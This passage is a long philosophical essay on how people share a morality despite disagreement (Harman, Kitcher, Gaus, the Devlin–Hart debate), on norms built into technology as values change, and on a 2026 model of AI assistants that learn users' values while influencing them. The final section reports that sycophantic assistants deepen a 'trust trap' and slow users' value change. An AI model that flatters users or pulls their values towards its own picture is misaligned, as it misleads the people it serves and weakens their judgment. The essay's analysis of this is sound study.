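Gallie thought argument could still be useful, because evidence may give a particular person a good reason to change sides even if it could never convince everyone. He hoped that people who understood the nature of their dispute would come to value their opponents as critics. But he feared that some would decide to silence their opponents once they gave up hope of persuading them.

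The siblings can't argue indefinitely, because their mother comes out of hospital next week. Societies, too, often have to act before their members agree. Gilbert Harman, Philip Kitcher and Gerald Gaus each offer an account of how people can share a morality without first agreeing on their values.

### Harman's tacit bargain

Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that a morality arises when people reach a tacit agreement about how to treat one another. Each person intends to behave in a certain way provided that the others do too, and they adjust to one another until their intentions roughly fit. They may want the agreement for different reasons.

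Harman's main evidence is that most people think it much worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Nearly everyone agrees, for instance, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others who need organs. Concern for human life doesn't easily explain this, since killing the one would save more lives. Harman argues that the difference arose because people of unequal wealth and strength had to agree on the rules. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others, whereas a strict duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, and the rich and strong would do most of the helping.

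Some invented numbers show how the bargain might go. Suppose that each person loses 1 by refraining from harm and gains 5 from being safe from others, so the rule leaves everyone better off by 4. Under a strict duty to help, a rich woman loses 6 and gains 1, while a poor man loses 1 and gains 6. The duty would leave him better off by 5, but she refuses because it would leave her worse off by 5. She might still accept a duty to help when the burden is small and the need is desperate, because rich people sometimes need rescuing too.

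On this account, people settle a contested norm by renegotiating it. In December 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up roughly three-quarters of the city's bus passengers, stopped riding its segregated buses. They stayed off them for more than a year. They didn't have to persuade the bus company of any theory of justice, because the company was losing their fares. (In the end a court ruling, which the Supreme Court upheld, desegregated the buses, so bargaining did only part of the work.)

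Bargains, however, favor the side with more power. If Black residents had been only a tenth of the passengers, the company could have ignored the boycott, but their complaint against segregation would have been just as valid. People who have nothing to offer and no way to make trouble, such as a small nation facing a much stronger army, can expect the worst terms.

Harman can accept this, because he set out to explain why moralities have the content they do. If the powerful have shaped them, we would expect a strict duty not to harm and a weak duty to help. He also allowed that people can criticise an agreement for being incoherent. This criticism applied to Americans who professed that all men are created equal but made some of them stand at the back of the bus.

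This reply defends the explanation, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a new norm is better. A segregationist who never believed in equality holds coherent views. There is also another possible explanation. People may treat the duty to help as weaker than the duty not to harm because a person can avoid harming everyone in the world by leaving them alone, but nobody could help them all. If so, people might have arrived at the same two duties even if they had all been equally rich and strong.

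### Kitcher and the repair of altruism

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher tries to derive a standard of moral progress from the function of ethics. Early human beings, he argues, cared about one another enough to live in small bands, but not reliably. If someone took too much of the meat, the resulting fight could threaten the band. Chimpanzees have similar problems and spend hours grooming one another to restore the peace. Kitcher suggests that tens of thousands of years ago human beings found a more efficient remedy by discussing how they should behave and agreeing on rules. He therefore regards ethics as a social technology whose original function was to remedy failures of altruism, cases where people ignore what others want or need.

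Kitcher thinks that ethics improves as a technology does, by doing its job more fully, more reliably or with less effort. His examples include the rejection of slavery and the shift from an old form of vengeance, in which a killer's relative could die for the crime, to punishing the killer. In the town, sons could ignore how tired their sisters were, and under the new norm they have to take notice. This is progress by Kitcher's standard, whatever the residents think fairness means.

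In *Moral Progress* (2021) he adds that people can measure progress by the problems they overcome, without knowing the goal. Doctors improve medicine this way, although none has a complete account of perfect health.

The weak point is that people also disagree about what ethics is for. The heart's function does not depend on what anyone believes, but people have used moral rules to please gods, to produce admirable characters and to unite a tribe against its enemies. Kitcher himself says that ethics acquired further functions over time and that these can conflict. The neighbour might say that morality exists to make people good sons and daughters, and that keeping the peace between siblings is a minor benefit. Even if Kitcher is right about the original function, it need not bind anyone now. One of the first electronic computers was built to calculate artillery tables, but that does not determine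 how people should use computers today.

Kitcher answers that the original problem remains. People now affect strangers on the other side of the world, so there are more failures of altruism to remedy than there were in a band of fifty. Other things people want from ethics also depend on a society stable enough to pursue them. He denies that anyone, including philosophers, has the expertise to settle moral disputes for everyone else. He thinks people should instead try to approximate a conversation among all those affected, in which nobody relies on false beliefs about the facts and everyone looks for an outcome the others can live with.

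This is a sensible way to hold such a conversation, but it assumes that everyone's wishes count. A defender of a caste system rejects that assumption, and could add that his system keeps the peace with very little effort. Kitcher would say that the system hides the failures of altruism without remedying them. Kitcher would be right by his own standard, which the defender doesn't share. That standard is most useful among people like the two residents, who probably agree that an exhausted daughter's wishes matter but disagree about what else matters.

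### Gaus's test against having no rule

Gaus, who doubted that anyone could steer a complex society, also asked what gives a moral rule authority over people who disagree. In Lister's (2011) review of Gaus's book *The Order of Public Reason*, a woman who tells her brother that he must do his share is claiming the standing to give orders to an equal. Gaus thought such a claim is authoritarian unless her brother has sufficient reason of his own to accept the rule, though his reason may differ from hers.

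Gaus tests a rule by imagining "Members of the Public", slightly idealised versions of real people who reason well but keep their own values. They compare possible rules with one another and with having no rule at all, which Gaus calls "blameless liberty" because nobody may then blame others for what they do. A rule is eligible only if every member prefers it to blameless liberty.

Gaus also limits what members may propose. A rule must be general and understandable to everyone. It may not threaten anyone's bodily integrity, basic liberties or control over the resources they need to live. Nobody may support a rule merely because she knows it will favor her.

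Suppose the town is considering three rules about ageing parents. Under rule A, all the children give equal hours. Under rule B, each gives time or money according to their means. Under rule C, the daughters do the work. If there is no rule, each child does as he or she likes and nobody may complain. Three groups of residents rank the options like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
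| Best | A | B | B |
| Second | B | A | A |
| Third | no rule | no rule | C |
| Worst | C | C | no rule |

Rule C fails because groups 1 and 2 would rather have no rule. It would fail sooner if its supporters liked it only because they had sisters. Rules A and B pass because every group prefers either one to no rule. Gaus would eliminate A if everyone preferred B, but group 1 prefers A. So both rules remain, and the residents can't choose between them unanimously.

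A vote would pick B by two groups to one. Gaus does not generally accept this solution, because people disagree about which way of voting or bargaining is best. He relies on social practice instead. People gain by following the same rule as those around them, so once enough of them happen to follow one rule, the rest have a reason to follow it too.

To see how this could work, suppose that the groups are equally large and everyone follows either A or B. Following a rule is worth 3 times the share of people who follow it to someone who likes it best, and 2 times that share to someone who likes it second best. Let *a* be the share following A. People in group 1 do better with A as long as

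3*a* > 2(1 − *a*)

which is true when *a* is above 40 per cent. People in the other groups do better with A only when it has more than 60 per cent. If half the town starts with A, everyone first follows their favourite rule. That leaves A with a third of the town, so group 1 gives in and the whole town follows B. But if 70 per cent start with A, the whole town ends up with A, although two-thirds of the residents would have preferred B.

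Gaus holds that whichever rule people come to follow has authority, even if they came to follow it by accident, because everyone had reason to prefer it to no rule and it is now the one their neighbours follow.

Critics can object that this favours the status quo. If the town has always followed A, nobody gains by abandoning it alone, and on Gaus's view A binds even the two groups who want B. Gaus can reply that his test does not protect every old custom, since rule C would have no authority even if the town had followed it for centuries. The supporters of B may also keep arguing for it, and meanwhile they have a reason to follow A because they too prefer it to having no rule.

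Lister describes the end of Gaus's book as a sermon against undermining a justified moral order because it falls short of one's own standards of justice, and he thinks this misunderstands what critical moral and political philosophy is for. He also sees no reason for Gaus to reject democratic decisions. If an accident of history can give authority to one of several acceptable rules, it can do the same for one of several acceptable voting procedures. The town could then vote for B. The vote could show everyone that most of their neighbours want to change, as the poll did for the students in San Diego, although it couldn't control what people blame one another for.

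Voting doesn't remove another bias. Every rule is compared with having none, which gives a veto to people who are content without a rule but not to those who suffer without one. If a fourth group would rather have no rule than any of the three, nothing passes, and the other groups can't hold anyone to a duty of care. Lister reports an example from the book, in which Gaus concludes that a strong right to welfare fails because people who believe that aid should go only to the deserving would reject it.

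Gaus defends this baseline by asking people to set aside their particular values and think of themselves only as agents. He believes they would then all agree that a person needs no permission to act as she likes, and that anyone who interferes with her must justify doing so. But having no rule is not neutral for a frail man whose children have all decided to do as they like. Someone who puts care for the weak above liberty could reasonably want a different baseline.

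Gaus asks people to rank rules one at a time. It is also hard to see how they could do this if, as he later stressed, a rule's effects depend on the other rules in force. For example, equal hours may be a good rule where employers give leave but a cruel one where they don't.

People sometimes need no common rule. Gaus says that rights such as privacy and private property give each person authority to decide by her own values within a limited sphere. If families left one another alone, each could care for its parents in its own way. This works well until people disagree about where the private sphere ends, as they did in a famous British debate in the 1950s and 1960s.

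### Devlin and Hart

In 1957 a committee under Lord Wolfenden recommended that private sex between consenting men should no longer be a crime. It said there must be a realm of private morality that is not the law's business. Two years later Patrick Devlin attacked this idea in a lecture, which Hart criticized in turn.

In Bassham's reconstruction in *Legislating Morality* (2012), Devlin argues that no society can exist without shared moral ideas, which hold it together. He reasons that a society may protect whatever it needs to exist, and concludes that it may use the criminal law to protect its shared morality, even against acts that injure nobody directly.

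Devlin argued that private vice could harm a society in several ways. A drunkard makes himself less useful to others. His vice may also spread, and while one man drunk in a remote cottage is no danger, half the population drunk every night would be. Devlin also thought that most people take their morality as a whole from their religion, so someone who stops believing in one part of that morality may lose faith in the rest.

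According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, Devlin thought the immorality of an act gave lawmakers a reason to forbid it, but they had to weigh this reason against liberty, privacy and the likely effects of a ban. He rejected the idea that any part of morality was closed to the law in advance. He thought the law should punish cruelty to animals and tolerate private homosexual acts, and by 1964 he had publicly supported reform, although readers often take him to have wanted homosexuality to remain a crime.

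Hart complained that Devlin's central claim was unclear. If Devlin meant that a society is identical to its shared morality, then every moral change ends one society and begins another by definition, and nobody has any reason to fear such an ending. If he meant that societies fall apart when their morality changes, he needed evidence and had offered none. In a 1967 University of Chicago Law Review article, Hart considered another possibility, that the majority has a right to defend its moral surroundings from change because it values them.

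Devlin replied in 1965 that departures from shared morality, like subversive acts, do not always threaten society. He claimed only that both can threaten it, so the law can't rule out acting against either. Bassham thinks that Devlin and Hart were partly talking past each other. When Devlin denied that something was "not the law's business", he meant that it could conceivably become the law's business. Hart used the phrase for things that the law should leave alone except in unusual circumstances. Hair length is not the law's business in Hart's sense, even though a serious outbreak of lice might justify regulating it.

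But even if Devlin needs little evidence to show that private conduct could conceivably endanger a society, he still needs a good deal to show that the danger is serious enough to justify prison. Bassham awards Hart the debate by two and a half points to one. However, *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited* reports that well over half the contributors to a journal issue marking fifty years of Hart's reply thought Devlin had the better of the argument.

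### Evidence that a society is falling apart

Hart and Devlin agreed that a society needs some shared morality. Cuypers (2024) explains in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* that Hart accepted that no society could survive without rules against violence and theft and at least minimal rules about honesty, promises and fair dealing. It is an open question whether changing the rest of a shared morality also endangers a society.

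To test this, researchers would need a measure of social breakdown that doesn't include the norm in question. If they counted the decline of traditional marriage as breakdown, a change in sexual morality would always seem to cause it. Murder rates, tax evasion, political violence and how often strangers return a lost wallet would be fairer measures.

Researchers would then want to compare similar places that changed at different times. England and Wales decriminalised private homosexual acts in 1967, Scotland in 1980 and Northern Ireland in 1982. Northern Ireland, which kept the old law longest, also came closest to breaking down in those years, but for religious, national and political reasons that had almost nothing to do with sexual morality. With only three cases, one unrelated conflict can hide any effect. These are also the dates when the law changed, and accepted morality may have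 changed earlier or later.

Hart noted that European countries that had long ago stopped punishing homosexual acts showed no sign of disintegrating, even where the public still strongly disapproved. Bassham adds that religious belief has since declined steeply. In a 2005 survey, 19 per cent of people in the Czech Republic, 23 per cent in Sweden and 38 per cent in the United Kingdom said they believed in God, and none of these countries was near collapse. This is good evidence against a rapid breakdown. Bassham also says that civic bonds have remained strong, but he offers no measure of them, so they may still be weakening slowly.

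Some conservatives predict this. The American judge Robert Bork argued that well-behaved unbelievers are living on moral capital left by earlier religious generations, which will eventually run out. This could be true, but unless its supporters say roughly when the capital will run out and what will happen then, no amount of good behaviour can count as evidence against it.

Devlin's claim that people hold their morality as a whole is easier to test, because Gallup has asked Americans about many kinds of conduct in the same surveys. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose sharply between 2001 and 2022, but about nine in ten people called extramarital affairs wrong in both years. Americans evidently did not abandon the rest of their sexual morality. Devlin might point to polygamy, which 7 per cent accepted in 2003 and 23 per cent in 2022, and some related norms may well loosen together.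 But Gallup questions different people each year, so it would take a study that followed the same people to show whether those who gave up one norm also gave up others.

A fair test would also count the dangers of refusing to change. Many white Southerners accepted segregation as part of their morality, and some people committed bombings and murders to defend it.

Even conclusive evidence would not settle the whole dispute. Devlin wrote that what matters is "not the quality of the creed but the strength of the belief in it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that stricter enforcement of apartheid's racist rules might have kept that society going for longer, but this would have been no reason to enforce them. Evidence about cohesion can show what a society is likely to lose by changing a norm, but people need other values to decide whether to accept the loss.

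People can defend a shared morality for its own sake without predicting social collapse. One traditional argument is that a rule that has lasted for centuries reflects the experience of many generations. Hart answered that there was no reason for a morality that had been developing for centuries to stop developing in the 1950s. Cuypers defends a more limited conservatism. He does not object to sexual pluralism among consenting adults, but he thinks sex with corpses or animals is absolutely forbidden and this prohibition needs no further justification, because it belongs to the bedrock of morality.

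Most people will agree with Cuypers about corpses and animals. But many people in Devlin's time were equally certain about homosexuality, and Cuypers gives no test for telling bedrock from a prejudice that may yet fade. The natural way to distinguish them is to point out that animals suffer and can't consent, and that the dead person's family would be horrified. But a prohibition that rests on such reasons is not bedrock in his sense.

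*Taking Law Seriously* (Cane, 2006) suggests that Devlin was more interested than his critics in what democratic lawmakers should do when people disagree and no argument will bring them to agree. Devlin thought lawmakers should consider what right-minded people would think, rather than count how many people hold each view. His proposed test was whether twelve randomly chosen jurors would all condemn the conduct after discussing it.

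Such a jury would seldom be unanimous on a contested norm, so Devlin's test gives the law less power over these norms than his comparison of vice with treason suggests. Even if a jury were unanimous and cared nothing for privacy, there is no sign that Devlin would have let the police intrude on people's private lives. He treated liberty and privacy as limits on how a society may enforce its shared morality, whether or not its members valued them.

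## Norms built into technology while values change

Once people have settled on a norm, they can build it into the things they use. In the early 1970s American regulators wanted people to wear seat belts, but most drivers didn't. Nearly all 1974-model cars therefore had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front had buckled up. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could trigger it. Many owners disconnected it, and in October 1974 Congress barred the regulators from requiring it.

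The seat-belt interlock was an embedded norm, a norm fixed in the design, code or training of a technical system. A driver can break an ordinary norm and take the consequences, but she had to tamper with the interlock to drive unbelted. Congruence is how well a system's embedded norms fit the values of the people it affects at a given time. The interlock never had much congruence. More often, an embedded norm fits well at first and then fits less well because people's values change while the system stays the same.

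### Whether things can carry values

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, two Dutch philosophers of technology, hold that an artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it to serve that value and its proper use does so because of that design. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A badly made pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because it fails to help the patient as its designers intended. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

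The American philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that artefacts carry values. In a 2014 chapter titled after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill", he argues that values belong to the people who make and use things. He asks where in the drawings for a bridge anyone could point to a value.

Pitt is right that steel and concrete have no desires, but van de Poel and Kroes need only claim that a design makes some results more likely in ordinary use and that its makers chose it for that reason. A driver who thought wearing a seat belt was her own choice still had to buckle up to get to work. The dispute also affects what people try to change when something goes wrong. Better instructions may be enough if people are misusing a good design, but if the design is at fault, someone has to alter it.

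The condition about intention is less convincing. A recommender system might keep leading its users into echo chambers although its makers only wanted to please customers. On this account, it doesn't embody untruth, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel answers that the designers have a duty to redesign the system once such harm becomes regular. Michael Klenk would drop the condition and look at what an artefact allows people to do. For congruence, effects matter more than intentions, since bad design can harm people whatever the designer intended.

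Steinert (2024), in *Maintenance of Value and the Value of Maintenance*, objects that such accounts concentrate on the design stage and neglect the decades that follow. People who repair and upgrade a technology also preserve or alter its values. His example is the combustion engine, which, with its supporting infrastructure, has stabilised a way of life centred on independence and on the car as a status symbol. In Germany, attempts to introduce a general speed limit on motorways still meet strong resistance from drivers and the car lobby. This may be a case of value lock-in, in which a system keeps values from changing when they otherwise would, although some Germans would probably enjoy driving fast even if earlier generations had built a different transport system.

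### From animal welfare to square centimetres

To build a value into a technology, designers first have to work out which norms would serve it, and then turn those norms into requirements that a builder can check. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) discusses one example, the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm that serves it is that hens must have room to move, nest and perch. A 1999 directive turned this norm into requirements for the cages it still allowed, including at least 750 square centimetres for each hen (about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper) and 15 centimetres of perch.

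Each step can go wrong separately. Meeting the norm may not fulfill the value, because hens with a nest and a perch can still suffer if breeders have selected them to lay so many eggs that their bones weaken. Meeting the requirement may not fulfill the norm if a perch of the right length hangs where no hen can use it. A farmer may also ignore the requirement and squeeze in an extra bird. An inspector with a tape measure would catch the extra bird but might miss the other two failures.

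### Five kinds of value change

Even if every step works, the value itself may change. *Design for value change* (2018) proposed a taxonomy of such changes, and van der Weij and colleagues give a case of each kind:

- A new value appears. Sustainability emerged in the twentieth century, perhaps in response to growing environmental problems, and it is now a core value in the design of energy systems.
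- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. People have always valued health, but it became a concern in designing wind turbines only after studies found that their noise could harm people living nearby.
- Priorities shift. Car designers first concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers, and have gradually paid more attention to pedestrians and cyclists.
- People understand a value differently. Privacy once meant mainly a room of one's own, and now people usually define it in terms of data.
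- People specify a value differently. Lawmakers may care no more about hens than before and still demand different cages.

An older meaning of privacy can also come back. People felt that Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera, intruded on their privacy even when it wasn't recording. Someone at dinner with a wearer might feel uncomfortable no matter how securely Google stored the data.

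Social media is harder to classify. At first, many people wanted platforms such as Facebook and Twitter to leave users' posts largely alone, for the sake of free speech. As fake news and polarisation spread, truth and harm prevention began to guide decisions about what to allow. People valued truth long before Facebook, and only its relevance to a platform's rules was new, but Van der Weij and his co-authors call both truth and harm prevention new values. They concede that the change in car design could count as a new specification of safety.

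So whether a value has changed, or only its details, depends partly on how generally someone describes the value, as with the Catholic teaching on executions. The description can affect who gets to decide. Most people would let an engineer work out the details of safety, but fewer would let her decide whose safety matters more.

### Explaining a change and judging it

A designer who learns that values have changed still has to decide whether the design should change too. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, separates explaining a change from judging whether it was good. His example is the contraceptive pill, which reached the Netherlands in the early 1960s, shortly before sexual morality there became much more liberal.

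The pill helped to cause this change, but not simply by making casual sex safer. Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages, and many Dutch people's private views had probably begun to shift before the pill arrived. The pill was less of a taboo because women did not take it at the moment of having sex, and some took it for medical reasons. Dutch doctors were also much more willing to prescribe it than unreliable contraceptives, which they had been reluctant to prescribe because they didn't want to add to the number of abortions. By 1976, about 40 per cent of Dutch women used the pill.

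Someone can accept all this and still think the new morality is better or worse than the old. Van de Poel says a value change may be progress, regress, morally neutral, or too uncertain to judge. He doubts that the pill changed what was morally acceptable, as opposed to what people believed was acceptable. He suggests treating a justified value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable. New evidence or experience may lead to such a change.

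On this view, turbine designers should respond to good evidence about noise, but they would have no such reason to follow a change in opinion produced only by a clever advertising campaign. Congruence with people's values is therefore not always good. The separate waiting rooms in Southern bus stations suited the white passengers who wanted them, but a system that perfectly matched those passengers' values would have been unjust.

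### A border gate and a reversed ranking

A small calculation shows how a norm built into technology stops matching people's values when those values change. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) describes how a computer could select norms by the values they support. In its example, an airport choosing border rules can either let all passengers cross freely, which supports free movement, or make them register their passports, which supports safety, but not both.

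Someone first ranks the values. The lowest gets 1 point, and every other value gets 1 more than all the values below it put together:

*u*(*v*) = 1 + the sum of *u* for all values ranked below *v*

Three values would thus get 4, 2 and 1 points, and two values get 2 and 1. Each norm scores the points of the values it supports, and the program selects the compatible norms with the highest total. Lopez-Sanchez and her co-authors put free movement first. If the public later puts safety first, the scores are reversed:

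| | Free movement first | Safety first |
|---|---|---|
| Cross freely | 2 | 1 |
| Register passport | 1 | 2 |
| Selected norm | Cross freely | Register passport |

Suppose free movement ranked first when the airport installed its gates, so they were built to open for everyone. After the ranking changes, the program would select registration if someone ran it again. The gates would keep opening for everyone until someone paid to replace them.

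If the airport must keep the norms already in force, the program can add only norms that don't conflict with them. If free crossing is already in force, for example, the program can't add passport registration, however highly people rank safety. If the airport may drop old norms, the program weighs them against the new ones. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also let the program consider costs. In one of their examples, free crossing replaces an existing passport check because free crossing costs nothing. If free crossing instead costs 6, perhaps because an unchecked border would cause trouble with neighbouring countries, it exceeds the budget of 5 and the check stays. The airport could count the price of new gates in the same way.

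The ranking doesn't record how strongly people prefer one value to another. If 51 per cent put safety first one year and 49 per cent the next, an airport that always followed the majority would have to change its gates. Some delay between a change in values and a change in the system is therefore useful.

The result also depends on what people enter into the program. In the full example, which has five norms, one of the best solutions is to let everyone cross freely and make visitors fill in a form, although having to fill in a form makes crossing less free for them. The program allows this combination because its input lists a conflict between free crossing and a form for everyone, but none between free crossing and a form for some.

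Someone must also tell the program which values each norm supports. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) instead judges a norm by whether it moves the world into states that are better by the value in question. On that measure, passport registration could lose its advantage in safety if forgers learned to defeat it, even if nobody had changed their ranking of values.

### Looking ahead, monitoring and leaving room for change

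Van der Weij and colleagues recommend that designers try to anticipate value change. Designers can write scenarios that start from existing morality and imagine what disputes a new technology might cause and how those disputes might end. Researchers have also used models to explore how values might change around digital voice assistants and around gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Reading science fiction is another method, and it takes fewer resources.

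Such methods can warn designers of some possibilities, but the details are hard to foresee. In the Netherlands the contraceptive pill made little difference to the abortion rate, though someone in 1960 might have predicted that a reliable contraceptive would sharply reduce abortions. Van de Poel reports one possible explanation, which is that people came to see pregnancy as something they could plan, so a larger share of unplanned pregnancies ended in abortion. *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes a method for finding the causes of change in systems made up of people, rules and machines, but Van de Poel warns that a mechanism found in one case may not operate in another.

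Designers can also test a technology on a small scale and keep monitoring it after release. The tool ValueMonitor traces values in texts, including values the writers don't name, and large surveys such as the World Values Survey show how values are changing across whole societies. But a national survey may not reveal much about the values of the few hundred people who live beside a wind farm. The technology may also have caused the change it is supposed to follow. Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that social media can create a negative emotional climate that makes people care more about security. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) raises a similar concern about AI systems, which might shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

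Monitoring also takes time. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, van de Poel calls the speed of generative AI worrying because competing companies have hardly any time to think about values, let alone changing ones.

Designers can't foresee everything, but they can make a technology easier to adjust. An adaptable design lets people change the technology itself, for example by altering an app's settings. A design that is flexible in use lets people use the same technology differently, like a thermostat that they can also set by hand. Designers can also make a technology value-robust, so that it works acceptably without adjustment under several rankings or interpretations of the relevant values.

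Van der Weij and colleagues describe a value-robust design both as one that stays "good enough" when values change and as the one with the best average score across different sets of values. These can be different designs. Suppose an airport is choosing between an open border gate and random passport checks. The gate scores 10 if people put free movement first and 3 if they put safety first, while the checks score 6 either way. The gate has the better average, 6.5 against 6, but if the airport needs at least 5 in both cases, it should choose the checks. The designers also have to decide which sets of values to include, and they may leave out the one that people come to hold.

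### Who may change the settings

If people can easily improve a norm, they can usually make it worse just as easily. An owner who can override a thermostat to save energy can also override it to heat an empty house. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described the recent elections as a cultural tipping point towards prioritising speech. Some users welcomed the change as a return to free expression, and others thought Meta was abandoning truth and harm prevention. Meta could change its rules quickly whether or not the change was an improvement.

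A design that is hard to change protects a good norm from a careless or self-interested owner, but it also preserves a bad one. Designers could make some norms harder to change than others, as many constitutions do. An app, for example, could let users choose how it looks but make its privacy protections difficult to remove. But someone would have to decide which norms deserve this protection, and the designers' own values might need correcting.

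None of the proposed remedies establishes who may authorise a revision. Scenarios can be used to anticipate value change and surveys to detect it, but neither gives anyone the right to act on the result. Van de Poel asks who has the right to judge a value change, and whether experts or a democratic process should decide, but leaves the question open. In practice, the people who maintain a system may settle the question without noticing. Steinert points out that they can embed values the system's designers never intended. A programmer who changes a default setting in a routine update may change a norm for millions of people, even though no rule of change authorises her to do so.

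Sometimes a legislature can supply the authority, as Congress did with the interlock. The European Union's member states agreed on the rules for hens in 1999 but gave farmers until 2012 to adjust and get rid of the old cages. But a software company can change its product many times in thirteen years.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that traditional polls and other ways of adding up preferences are too slow for governing AI and give no legitimate way to extend past preferences to new situations. It proposes AI-assisted deliberation to identify people's underlying values, and systems that could quickly work out responses from those values while preserving democratic principles. Such a system might give a government a good estimate of what its citizens would want, but the citizens would not have agreed to anything, and they would need a way to overrule the estimate when it was wrong.

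## AI systems that learn human values and also influence them

An AI assistant can learn what its user wants and adjust, whereas an airport gate that opens for everyone keeps doing so even if passengers come to care more about safety. Suppose a woman has used an assistant for years to organise her mother's care. It has learned that she does most of the visits herself and rarely asks her brother, so it puts the visits in her diary, drafts her apologies to her employer and seldom suggests that he take a turn. Meanwhile, people around her are coming to expect sons to do as much as daughters. She might have come to expect this too, but the assistant's weekly plans make the old arrangement feel normal.

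If a researcher asked her whether the plans fit her values, she would say yes. The same answer from drivers about the seat-belt interlock would have been good evidence that the design suited them. Her answer is weak evidence, because the assistant may have helped keep her values from changing. A user's agreement with a system that influences her therefore doesn't show that the system has kept up with changes in her values.

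### A user, her assistant and a moving target

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind express this idea in equations. In their model, *V* stands for the values a user holds, *M* for the assistant's estimate of those values, and *E* for the values that would serve her best in her present surroundings. Each is a list of sixty numbers in most of their simulations, but a single number is enough to follow the argument. It might measure how equally someone thinks siblings should share the care of a parent.

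In the simplest version, two things change the user's values. Experience moves them towards *E*, and the assistant moves them towards *M*. The assistant's picture, in turn, moves towards whatever the user currently values:

rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

*w* is how fast the user learns from her surroundings, λ is how fast the assistant learns about her, and α is how strongly the assistant influences her. The researchers call α "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant more if it keeps closely to its picture of them. *M* is in effect a running average of the user's past values, so the assistant's influence always pulls her back towards them.

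Now suppose that *E* moves by 0.002 in every step, and that λ is 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, the researchers' usual settings. After a while all three quantities move at the same speed, with the user some way behind *E* and the assistant some way behind the user. The assistant closes a tenth of its gap to the user in each step, so it keeps pace with her when a tenth of the gap is 0.002. The gap is therefore 0.02. The user has to be far enough behind *E* for her learning to overcome the assistant's pull and still carry her forward by 0.002 a step. Writing *v* for the speed of *E*, her lag is

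lag = *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*)

which gives these results:

| Assistant's influence (α) | User's lag behind *E* | Assistant's lag behind *E* | Gap between user and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

In the last row, learning moves the user forward by 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012 each step and the assistant pulls her back by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010, so she moves forward by 0.002. She is 120 steps behind her surroundings, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence.

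The gap between user and assistant is the same in every row, so an auditor who checked only whether assistants matched their users would rate all three the same. The users in the model make the same mistake, because the chance that a user relies on her assistant for a task depends only on that gap. With the usual settings, that chance is exp(−5 × 0.02²), or 99.8 per cent, however far both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant, one that tells people what they want to hear, makes the trap harder to escape because its user thinks the gap is smaller than it is.

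The assistant also acts for the user based on *M*, which is further out of date than her own values. Tomašev and colleagues prove that when *E* moves steadily, any increase in α makes the combined result of her actions and the assistant's worse. In this model, then, any fixed amount of influence leads to a worse result than no influence.

They also consider people learning about the world through their assistants. If half of what the user learns reflects *M* instead of *E*, her lag at an influence of 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In another version, institutions respond to what people value, so *E* depends partly on the average of *V*. If institutions adjust at the same rate as people learn, *E* moves at half the speed that outside causes alone would give it. Assistants reduce this further because they slow down their users, which slows down the institutions. *E* moves at a third of that outside-cause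 speed with an influence of 0.1, and at a seventh with 0.5.

### After a sudden change

Surroundings can change suddenly, for example because of a new technology or an ecological crisis. In one set of simulations, Tomašev and colleagues abruptly moved *E* by 0.8 and counted the steps until the population's average results returned to 90 per cent of their previous level. Recovery took much longer when the assistants had more influence.

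In a harsher test, *E* moved by 1.5 at step 30 of 150. With an influence of 0.1, the population did badly at first but recovered quickly. With 0.5, the population was still far from the new *E* at the end, and people were still using their assistants heavily.

The researchers' own mathematics suggests that the second population was only slow to adapt, not trapped as they describe it. They prove in an appendix that the basic system is always stable, so if *E* stays put after a jump, users eventually reach it. With the usual settings, a user gets halfway to the new *E* in about 14 steps without AI influence, 25 steps with an influence of 0.1 and 80 steps with 0.5. With 0.5, the user would still have more than a third of the distance to go after 120 steps, when the simulation ended. Such a delay can do serious harm, particularly if *E* jumps again before people have caught up, but it is a milder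 problem than values that can never change.

Faster learning by the assistant removes much of the delay. Recovery times rose sharply when the influence was above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate was below 0.1. Under steady change, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the most strongly influenced user's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. An assistant that learned even faster could bring her lag close to 0.04, the lag of a user without AI influence.

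Tomašev and colleagues also simulated assistants that reduce their influence when the user is far from *E*. This wasn't enough by itself, because the assistant's picture stayed near the old values, so the assistant pulled the user back towards them when its influence returned. The problem went away when the assistant also learned faster after the jump. But such an assistant would need to know how far its user was from *E*, and the researchers admit that a real one would have to rely on indirect signals.

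### What the model takes for granted

*E* is the most questionable part of the model, because it treats the best values as a fact about a person's surroundings. The two residents who disagreed about the town's new norm for sons would also disagree about an assistant that slowed the change. One would say it was holding people back, and her neighbour would say it was protecting something worth keeping. The equations count the delay as a loss in either case.

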